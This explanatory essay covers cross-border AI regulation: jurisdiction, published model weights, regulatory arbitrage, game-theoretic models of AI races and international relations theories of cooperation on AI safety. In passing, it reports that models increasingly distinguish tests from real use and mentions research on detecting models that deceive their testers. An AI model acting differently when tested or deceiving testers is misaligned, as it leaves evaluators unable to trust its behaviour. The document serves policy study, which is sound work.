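# Cross-border AI regulation: global governance theory, data sovereignty and international coordination on safety

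## Why does AI regulation cross borders?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws, standards and pledges that governments use to try to shape how companies build, sell and use AI systems. Much of the current debate concerns general-purpose models, which learn from very large collections of text, images and other data and can then write, translate, produce computer code or answer questions on almost any subject. Companies in the United States and China make most of these models, but people use them almost everywhere. Of the 2024 models that the research group Epoch AI classed as notable, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the science for governments.

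Law is more local than AI, because states make it and their police, courts and inspectors generally have power only within their own borders. A regulator in Nairobi who wants to change how a chatbot behaves will usually have to get a company in California or Hangzhou to change it, and a regulator in Washington has little control over the copies of an American model that run in other countries.

### Making law and enforcing it

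International lawyers call a state's authority over people, things and events its jurisdiction. They distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make binding rules, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel people to obey them, for example by seizing a server or making an arrest. The classic statement comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state was broadly free to apply its own law, in its own courts, to acts abroad, but needed permission to exercise power on another state's territory. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), by a group of Chinese and European lawyers, finds that the limit on enforcement still holds, but that states have less freedom to apply their law to acts abroad. States now cite a legal basis when they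 regulate foreigners abroad, and they object when others overreach.

That basis must be a genuine connection between the state and the thing it regulates. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six kinds. Territory covers whatever happens inside the state. Nationality covers the state's own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the United States can forbid its firms to bribe officials abroad. Under the effects principle, a state may regulate conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect at home; competition law is the usual example. The other three grounds are narrower and cover harm to the state's nationals, threats to its security, and a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, that any state may punish.

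An extraterritorial rule binds people or firms outside the territory of whoever made it. Such rules are common, and international law permits many of them. Several states may have a valid claim to regulate the same act, and customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do, has no rule for deciding whose claim comes first.

### One model, six places

Take an invented model, Heron, which an American company sells as a chatbot and image generator.

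To build Heron, the company's software copies text and pictures from websites in dozens of countries, and each of those countries can argue that the copying touched its territory or its residents. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers companies elsewhere that handle EU residents' personal data, but such claims can be hard to enforce. Clearview AI, an American company, says it has gathered more than 60 billion photos from the internet for its facial recognition service. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined it roughly €100 million in all and the company ignored them, according to the privacy campaign group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. Noyb is Clearview's opponent, but the Italian regulator's experience supports its account. Italy's €20 million fine of 2022 was still unpaid three years later, and Biometric Update's *Italian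 regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) describes a commissioner working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to give the company official notice of it. A criminal case may be easier to enforce than a fine, because authorities could act against Clearview's managers if they travel to Europe.

The chips come from Taiwan. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips above 90%. The firm's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported. The Taiwanese government controls the territory where TSMC's Taiwan factories stand, so it can license them or hold back shipments. This power is strong but imprecise, because the chips leave before anyone has trained anything on them, and the same hardware can be used for Heron or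 a weather forecast. Control over its own territory gives the government no right to enter an American data centre and check how the chips are being used.

Training takes place in that data centre. The company runs the data through the chips until it has a set of learned numbers, the model weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. The United States has jurisdiction over training through both territory and nationality, so it can demand tests and records or halt the work. Other countries have much less power over it, as a British copyright case illustrates. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both sides accepted that the training, in the United States, had copied Getty's pictures. But Getty could not prove that any relevant act took place in the UK, so the High Court never had to apply British copyright law to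 the training. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, a law firm's note on the judgment of November 2025, summarises the rule as "no UK act, no UK infringement". Getty also argued that the finished weights were themselves unlawful copies. The court accepted that intangible weights could count as an "article" under the statute, but held that these were not "infringing copies", according to AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* discusses Getty's appeal, due a year later, in which it would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. If the High Court's view stands, a developer can train a model where copyright law suits it and offer the result in Britain.

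The company then puts Heron on servers near Dublin. Because the servers are on its territory, Ireland can inspect the building, demand records from the operator or order it to switch Heron off. It cannot stop the company from running another copy elsewhere. With cloud computing, it may be hard to say where a computation happens, since the work can be spread over servers in several countries, and van Benthem and colleagues point out that the state with the server may have little stake in the case. Foreign investigators who want Heron's logs can ask Ireland for help, which is slow, or order a company in their own country that controls the logs to produce them. It remains unsettled whether such an order counts as enforcement abroad, and van Benthem and colleagues found too little state practice to take a view.

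A user in São Paulo now opens Heron in a browser. Nothing about the company is Brazilian, but Brazil can claim jurisdiction by treating the service as conduct that starts abroad and finishes on its territory (objective territoriality), or by relying on the service's effects in Brazil. The EU and, arguably, China take the first approach in their data protection laws. If the law depended on where the server was, companies could choose their law by choosing where to process data. AI laws have also begun to apply based on the user's location. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's do so wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers whose systems produce output for use in the Union, partly to prevent circumvention, according to a passage from the Act quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) lists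 access to domestic markets among the usual grounds for such rules, and market access is also what makes companies obey them. Brazil could fine any local subsidiary or block the site, but it could not send inspectors to California to watch the company retrain the model or to read its private test results.

The user has Heron make a sexual picture of a woman in Nairobi, who has never used the product, and posts it. Something similar happened in December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). Kenya can claim jurisdiction because the harm occurred on its territory and because of the victim's nationality. A teaching module from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, lists both as bases for jurisdiction over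 cybercrime, although lawyers have mostly reserved the second for terrorism and attacks on officials. Kenya may have the strongest reason to act of the countries involved, but also the least power to do so. The user is in Brazil, the server in Ireland and the company in the United States, and Kenyan police can't act in any of those countries without its consent. If the company has no office or money in Kenya, a Kenyan fine would achieve about as little as the Italian one did.

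Extending the effects principle to cover all cross-border harm would be hard to limit, because online almost anything can affect almost anything else, and nobody has settled how large an effect must be to justify jurisdiction. Van Benthem and colleagues worry that a loose test would gradually lead to every state having authority over everything.

### A service can be switched off

So far Heron has been a hosted service. Users send requests, and the weights stay on machines that the company controls. Regulators can therefore put pressure on a single firm, which can watch for misuse, close an account or roll out a fix to every user at once. A state with power over the firm can order it to do these things.

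Suppose the company publishes the weights instead. Anyone can then download Heron, run it at home and alter it, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove its safeguards far more easily than they could on a hosted model. "Once released, these weights cannot be recalled," they write. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take their copies down, which will deter casual users but not someone who has already saved the file or posted it elsewhere. The developer also can't make anyone install an update. Each state can still punish people who misuse a copy on its territory, but no state can control every copy by regulating a single firm. Washington could forbid the next release but could not undo this one. Theft of a hosted model's weights would create much the same situation, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

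Published weights also have benefits, some of which arise because borders exist. A hospital in Kenya could run Heron on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad, and local developers could adapt it to languages that the company had neglected. These benefits matter most where nobody can afford to train a leading model. However, in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. A safeguard that works only on hosted models may therefore protect against a given capability for only months.

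### Harm abroad and weaker rules elsewhere

Economists would call the harm to the woman in Nairobi an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. With AI, those people are often in another country. Bengio and colleagues give non-consensual sexual images as an example. The developer does not pay for the harm to victims, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. Borders make this worse because victims abroad do not vote in the country that could most easily regulate the developer. Externalities can also be good. If American testers find a flaw in Heron and the company repairs it, users in Brazil are safer at no cost to Brazil.

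Regulatory arbitrage is moving an activity to where the rules are weaker. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an essay of March 2026, compares it to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. An AI company could keep its headquarters in place and move only the step that a rule makes expensive, such as training. It is hard to say how often companies do this. The essay names no developer that has moved, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* only quotes a prediction that British regulation would drive platforms' servers abroad. Rules that apply according to where the user is reduce this incentive, because moving the servers no longer changes which law applies. They don't help when the company has no presence in the market or the model's weights are already public.

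### What a safety standard can require

Governments can set requirements through hard law, which is legally binding, or through soft law, which consists of non-binding principles, codes and pledges. Most international agreements on AI are soft law. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites non-binding examples such as ethics recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO and voluntary codes from the G7, and binding ones such as EU legislation and a 2024 Council of Europe convention.

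A safety standard, which can take either form, is a requirement meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm. People who call for "common safety standards" may mean any of three different things.

Countries can agree on a standard for what developers must test. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. Two countries can share this work through mutual recognition, where a test or certificate accepted in one also counts in the other. Mutual recognition requires trust in the tests, but the science behind them is weak. Bengio and colleagues found that results before release often fail to predict how models behave afterwards, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

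Another is a standard for what developers must report, such as serious incidents, safety plans or details of the training data. Companies know far more about their models than any government does, and regulators in countries with no developers of their own know the least. A report made to the US government helps regulators in Kenya only if someone shares it with them.

The most demanding kind of standard prohibits anyone from building or releasing certain models. Many companies have published conditional promises of this general type, committing to add safeguards or limit access if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. The effectiveness of an international prohibition depends on which countries it covers. If thirty states forbid the release of weights for models above some level of danger and one state permits it, people in all thirty-one can download them.

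### Whether to coordinate

Bengio and colleagues present the arguments for and against international coordination without taking a side. They write that without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harm that crosses borders and with firms that relocate to escape strict rules. Some governments lack the staff and expertise to regulate well on their own, and incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective. United Nations University's essay adds that a patchwork of rules may entrench the largest firms, because start-ups, unlike multinationals, often cannot afford lawyers for dozens of regimes. A government may also hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other governments will not slow theirs.

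Coordination also constrains national sovereignty, and negotiations among countries with different priorities and values can drag on. A common rule leaves less room to fit the law to local institutions and to experiment. The loss of experimentation matters more in AI than in most fields. Several governments based their strictest duties on how much computing power was used to train a model. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, which may make training thresholds a poorer guide to danger. A country can amend a threshold in its own law, but changing the same threshold in a treaty would require every party's agreement. Kerry and colleagues defend the present variety of efforts partly because they serve as natural experiments, some of which will fail.

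Bengio has personally gone further than the report. Just Security quotes him comparing AI to the management of nuclear risks to argue that agreement is now in every country's rational interest. That is more plausible for some standards than for others. If Brazil and Kenya require different forms for incident reports, the main drawback is extra paperwork, and one of them may find a better form. But if only one of them lets developers publish the weights of a dangerous model, its decision in effect applies to both, because published weights can be downloaded from anywhere.

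## What kind of cooperation problem is AI safety?

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes AI as a set of loosely connected problems. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to tell those problems apart. Brazil and Kenya could agree on one form for incident reports without having to enforce the agreement, because neither would gain by going back to its own form. A country that promised to keep the weights of dangerous models private would have more reason to break its promise, since its developers could win users abroad while everyone else shared the danger.

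### Three games

In each table below, two countries choose at the same time. Each cell gives country A's payoff first and country B's second, in invented units. A pair of choices is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither country could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose each country can hold its developers to a pace that safety research can match, or let them race ahead.

| | B holds back | B races |
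|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists label its payoffs T for the temptation to cheat (5), R for the reward of mutual restraint (3), P for the punishment of mutual racing (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0), with T > R > P > S. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, uses the same structure for two rival states deciding whether to limit lethal autonomous weapons.

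Barrett (1999), an economist who studies environmental treaties, writes that in a single round of this game "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each country would rather break its promise whether or not the other keeps it. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for example through inspections and penalties.

Now suppose that each country fears an uncontrolled AI so much that it would rather pause alongside the other than get ahead alone.

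| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A carries on** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Pausing together and carrying on together are both stable. A country that broke away from a joint pause would see its payoff drop from 4 to 3, and one that paused alone would see it drop from 2 to 0. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A treaty here has to convince each government that the other will pause, but it may not need to punish anyone.

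Finally, suppose that two countries want to read each other's test results and only need a common format.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The agreement in this pure coordination game is self-enforcing. When countries set real standards, each usually wants the common format to be the one its own firms already use. The payoffs might then be 3, 2 for one format and 2, 3 for the other, and the countries would argue over which to pick, though neither would gain by leaving afterwards. The agreement would be just as stable if the shared test were useless, and Roberts and colleagues warn that the companies involved in setting standards have the least to gain from strict ones.

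### How quickly cheating must come to light

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. Suppose both governments follow a rule called a grim trigger, under which each holds back until it finds that the other has cheated, then races permanently. Suppose also that cheating takes k rounds to detect.

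A government that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A government that cheats gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that, worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If cheating is discovered after one round, δ must be at least 0.5. The minimum rises to about 0.79 if discovery takes three rounds and about 0.93 if it takes ten. A government with a patience of δ = 0.9 will keep its word if discovery takes six rounds, but not if it takes seven.

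Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two AI companies that care only about profit. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI while safety work advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading model gets ahead of the safety work, a disaster could end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace with safety work are both stable outcomes. At high levels, racing forever is no longer stable.

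Fudenberg and Koh then assume that companies can hide new models for a while before releasing them. At intermediate risk, companies keep holding back only if this lag is shorter than a critical length, because a company that speeds up in secret builds a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. At high risk the lag doesn't matter, since a company wouldn't benefit from racing even if it went undetected. They conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to an outside evaluator in residence, such as the research group METR, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

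The grim trigger is less reliable in practice than in the formula. If a player can win outright with three rounds of secret racing, the others never get to punish it, and the game is effectively a single round. A false alarm would also end cooperation permanently, because the rule never forgives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that very rapid progress makes the game more like a single round, and that some forgiveness can stop an error from setting off a lasting cycle of distrust.

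### How much trust a pause needs

In the stag hunt, each government has reason to pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Let p be the probability A assigns to B pausing. If A pauses, it can expect 4p. If it carries on, it can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pausing is better only if 4p ≥ p + 2, so p must be at least two-thirds. Two governments that both want a pause will still carry on if each puts the other's chance of pausing at 60%.

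With the same letters as before, though now R is larger than T, the threshold is

p ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)].

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI, used this comparison to list five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One is high trust, meaning a higher p. The other four lower the amount of trust needed:

- more to gain from cooperating together (a higher R)
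- less to lose from cooperating alone (a higher S)
- less to gain from exploiting someone else's caution (a lower T)
- worse results when nobody cooperates (a lower P)

In the pause table, changing any one of these four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half.

Policy can change some of these conditions. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make a drug company pay for much of the harm it causes, which lowers T. Industries can also police themselves, with mixed results. The US nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose penalties.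 In 2018, OpenAI tried to raise the rewards of cooperation by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before it did.

### Is the race to superintelligence a prisoner's dilemma?

The usual case for racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, disputes this argument. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the dangers of such a race make it a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. If each state would rather stop together than win a race that might kill everyone, then racing and stopping together are both stable outcomes.

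Whether they are right depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put this comparison into a model. Two states each race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, which hurts both states. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology. The model's formulas then give these results:

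| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 times | Both race, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt |
| Above about 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint no longer buys as much advantage.

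Unequal states behave differently. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both paused. It would be willing to pause, even if its rival kept racing, once a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe win would be good. The laggard would keep racing until a catastrophe was about 3.7 times as bad as that. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion, and a simple mutual promise would not fix it. A state that is far behind may still be harmless for a time. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that isn't very capable, or isn't very hostile, holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up.

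Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of the cost are rising, which would move the world towards the stag hunt. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls of Americans and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to what leaders in Beijing believe. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% figure is their own reading of surveys in which researchers disagreed widely.

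Public statements don't settle the matter either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, soon voiced support. Company leaders might say such things in a stag hunt, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company benefits if its rivals slow down.

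### When knowing more makes a race worse

A government deciding whether to pause will want to know how far along its rivals are, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge can increase the danger. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

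Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2, so differences in capability matter more than cutting corners.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
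|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would let the runner-up overtake it. When e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't tell when a race is close, so they have less reason to cut safety. In this model, such ignorance is never more dangerous than public knowledge. However, if teams already know their own capability, making everyone's public can reduce the danger when enmity is low and capability matters little.

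The result relies on the strong assumption that even the smallest lead is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also let luck affect who wins. Rivals who learn that they are far apart then compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close still cut corners. Public knowledge of their positions is the more dangerous condition only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. AI developers can take different technical routes and can't know in advance which will work, so it seems more realistic to assume that a small lead can be lost, at least until somebody is close to a decisive breakthrough.

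*Racing to the Precipice* appears to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, who want companies to reveal more. In its model, teams choose once, so information only affects how hard they compete. When players meet repeatedly, the same information also lets them see whether a rival has kept its word. A check that confirmed a developer was within an agreed limit, without disclosing how capable its best model was, might therefore keep most of the benefit of sharing information and avoid some of the danger.

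### Weakest links and best shots

Most AI risks involve more than two countries, so the outcome depends on how their separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the total supply of a public good, one that everybody enjoys whether or not they contributed to it, can be the sum of the contributions, the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 8, the total supply is 15, 2 or 8 depending on the rule. An extra unit from the middle country increases the supply only under the sum rule. Barrett sorted global public goods in a similar way in *Why Cooperate?*. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, and limiting climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions.

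Keeping dangerous model weights private is close to a weakest-link problem, because one state that allows their release undoes the caution of the rest. Misuse of AI to make biological weapons has a similar structure, because a novice can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

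Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that free riding, or leaving the effort to others, would be rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Their experiments strongly supported this. A country that is the weakest link lowers its own protection when it does too little, so it has a reason to do its part. But that incentive works only if the country wants the protection and has the means to provide it. A government that sees published model weights as its route to independence from foreign companies may not want the protection enough, and one without trained staff may need money and expertise from richer countries.

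The cooperation problem involves only the countries where someone can build a dangerous model. Roberts and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to develop and regulate AI was so concentrated that an agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to deal with the key risks. Such an agreement would be far simpler than a climate treaty, but the number of countries involved will grow if dangerous models become cheaper to build.

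Safety research is more like asteroid defence, where one successful effort can benefit everyone. If one laboratory found a reliable way to detect that a model was deceiving its testers, it could publish the method and every other developer could use it. One rich country might find the work worth paying for by itself, but each may wait for another to pay, so an agreement to share costs and results would be useful. Such an agreement would not ensure that anyone used the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to get developers to adopt good practice. If a method slows development, developers face the prisoner's dilemma again, because each can gain an advantage by not using it.

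For fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, the benefit of cooperation is closer to the sum of each country's efforts. Each country that prosecutes offenders reduces the harm somewhat, and the others still benefit if one country stays out. An agreement can therefore start with the countries where most of the offenders or companies are.

A race to superintelligence fits none of the three rules neatly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winning team's level of safety determines the world's, and a team improves its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions. If several superintelligent systems were running at once, any one of them might cause a disaster, so safety would also become a weakest-link problem.

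### Who the players are

The analysis so far treats each country as one player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments contain many people playing games of their own, and give the example of an American party trying to keep the presidency every four years. Elections can affect whether restraint is worthwhile. If leaders care only about their years in office and have a one-in-four chance of losing office each year, their δ can't be higher than 0.75. In the earlier example, that is enough for restraint if cheating is discovered within a year, but not if discovery takes three years.

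Companies can face a different game from their governments. A state would bear the full harm of a national catastrophe, but a company can lose no more than it owns, and Askell and colleagues note that this may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. So two governments could be in a stag hunt while their leading developers were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would then have to restrain its own companies before it could make credible promises to the other. Askell and colleagues doubt that national rules alone will manage this, because AI companies can relocate fairly easily. Companies also influence how governments see the game. According to Roberts and colleagues, some industry figures have used talk of an arms race to ask for more funding and less regulation at home.

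However, many people in companies care about more than profit. The assumption that companies seek only profit is meant as a worst case, and Askell and colleagues warn that it could be self-fulfilling. They also question whether being first is worth as much as people assume. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they have done better than the first entrant. If that were true of AI, T would be lower and racing less tempting.

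Nobody knows the real payoffs, and each side has to guess how the other sees them. Suppose A is in a stag hunt but thinks there is an even chance that B sees a prisoner's dilemma. A's confidence that B will pause then can't exceed one-half. That is below the two-thirds A needs, so A will carry on even if B would have paused. The first strategy Askell and colleagues recommend is to correct such mistaken beliefs, which may be easier than changing the payoffs.

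Cooperation also comes in degrees. A developer might spend half as much on safety as its rivals expected without breaking any clear promise, or might neglect a danger it had failed to foresee. Askell and colleagues point out that under a vague agreement there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. The detection formula counts the rounds until someone discovers cheating, and that number is unclear if nobody has defined cheating.

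## What do theories of international relations predict about AI rules?

Game models take each country's payoffs as given, while theories of international relations try to explain them. For example, they try to explain why a government might mind a rival's gain, trust a foreign inspector or keep to a principle that nobody can enforce. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) groups the main explanations by whether they rest on power, interests or ideas. It finds that scholars had mostly described international AI rules without explaining them. Most of the theories are older than modern AI. Their founders wrote about navies, tariffs and polluted seas, so predictions about AI have to be derived from the mechanisms they described.

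### Who gains more

Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Nobody can enforce a promise between two states, or reliably rescue one that its neighbours attack. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco concluded that a state may refuse a deal that would leave both sides better off, because a partner that grows stronger through the deal may later become an enemy.

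Grieco put this into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines. If V is a state's own gain and W is its partner's, the deal is worth

U = V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much the state minds a gap. Suppose an agreement to share safety research would bring the United States a gain of 4 and China a gain of 10, because China had more to learn. The United States would value it at 4 − 6k and refuse if k were above two-thirds. It might accept the same split with Canada, because an ally's gain is less alarming.

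A realist would expect Washington and Beijing to reject AI agreements that help the country that is behind catch up, even if the agreements would make both safer. A treaty in which the leader gave up part of its lead and got nothing to offset the loss would be evidence against this prediction.

Lieshout's main objection is that Grieco left out what happens without a deal. A state may hate that an ally gains more from their alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction. So if both governments believed an uncontrolled AI race might destroy them, a realist should expect them to accept quite a lopsided agreement. Relative gains also matter less when there are many competitors, since a state that gains slightly less from a deal than one rival may still become stronger against all the others. The pessimistic prediction is strongest for two near-equal rivals who fear each other more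 than they fear the technology.

### Safety for one, danger for another

Even states that want nothing from each other can end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this happens because many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid Germany's colonies and stop its trade. British assurances could not remove that threat, partly because no government can bind its successors.

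The security dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence, and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI seems to make that distinction hard to draw. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair its own networks or break into other people's, and an outsider who sees the model being trained can't tell which use the owner intends.

If Jervis is right, governments should agree earliest on measures that nobody could mistake for preparing an attack. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents stated that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which fits this prediction. Agreement on general-purpose models with strong hacking capabilities should come late. It would be evidence against the theory if governments jointly limited such models while nobody could separate their defensive uses from their offensive ones.

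Jervis also thought states would cooperate more easily if they could survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what a troublemaker on the Continent intended, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, had to react early. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's lead was large enough to survive a Soviet success. Supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Russians got there first. A government that expects AI to produce a sudden, decisive breakthrough will reason like the supporters, however large its present lead.

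Fear can also narrow the options officials consider. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memo about building a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but left out the possibility that neither would build.

### Making agreements cheaper

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepted that states are self-interested and have no government above them, but he was more hopeful about cooperation. He began with an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to protect itself. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off.

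If states could bargain like this, Kenya could pay a foreign developer, or its government, to make a model safer. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and free bargaining, and world politics has none of them. Keohane therefore argued that states create regimes to supply some of what is missing. Regimes are the principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in one field.

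He expected regimes to make other states' behaviour easier to predict, make breaking a promise more damaging and save negotiators from starting afresh each time, but not to do much enforcing. He compared the problem to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer too little for the good ones, so the owners of good cars stop selling. A dealer with a reputation to protect can make the sale possible. A government judging a foreign AI model is in much the same position as the car buyer, and a trusted testing institute could act as the dealer.

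Keohane's theory predicts that governments with overlapping interests will set up AI bodies that mainly collect and share information. He argued that regimes could outlast the dominance of the state that founded them, so governments should also keep using these bodies after a powerful backer loses interest. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) adds that demand for regimes grows as issues become more entangled, and that a regime which supplies good information creates demand for its own survival. The theory would be wrong about AI if these bodies collapsed as soon as the United States withdrew, even though the remaining members still had common interests.

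Some recent events fit these predictions. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments, as Li Yan notes in a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the OECD launched a framework for companies to report on their AI work, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, but the summits continued, and India hosted one in 2026.

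Keohane himself warned against assuming that an institution exists because it is useful. Governments may have created it for some other reason, often to look active. Better evidence of its usefulness would be a government that changed a decision because of information it could not have got alone.

### Norms and experts

Realists and institutionalists assume that governments already know what they want. Constructivists think that governments learn what they want partly from shared ideas about proper conduct, called norms. In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm spreads. In their account, campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough governments have done so, others follow because they want to look respectable, and eventually people take the norm for granted.

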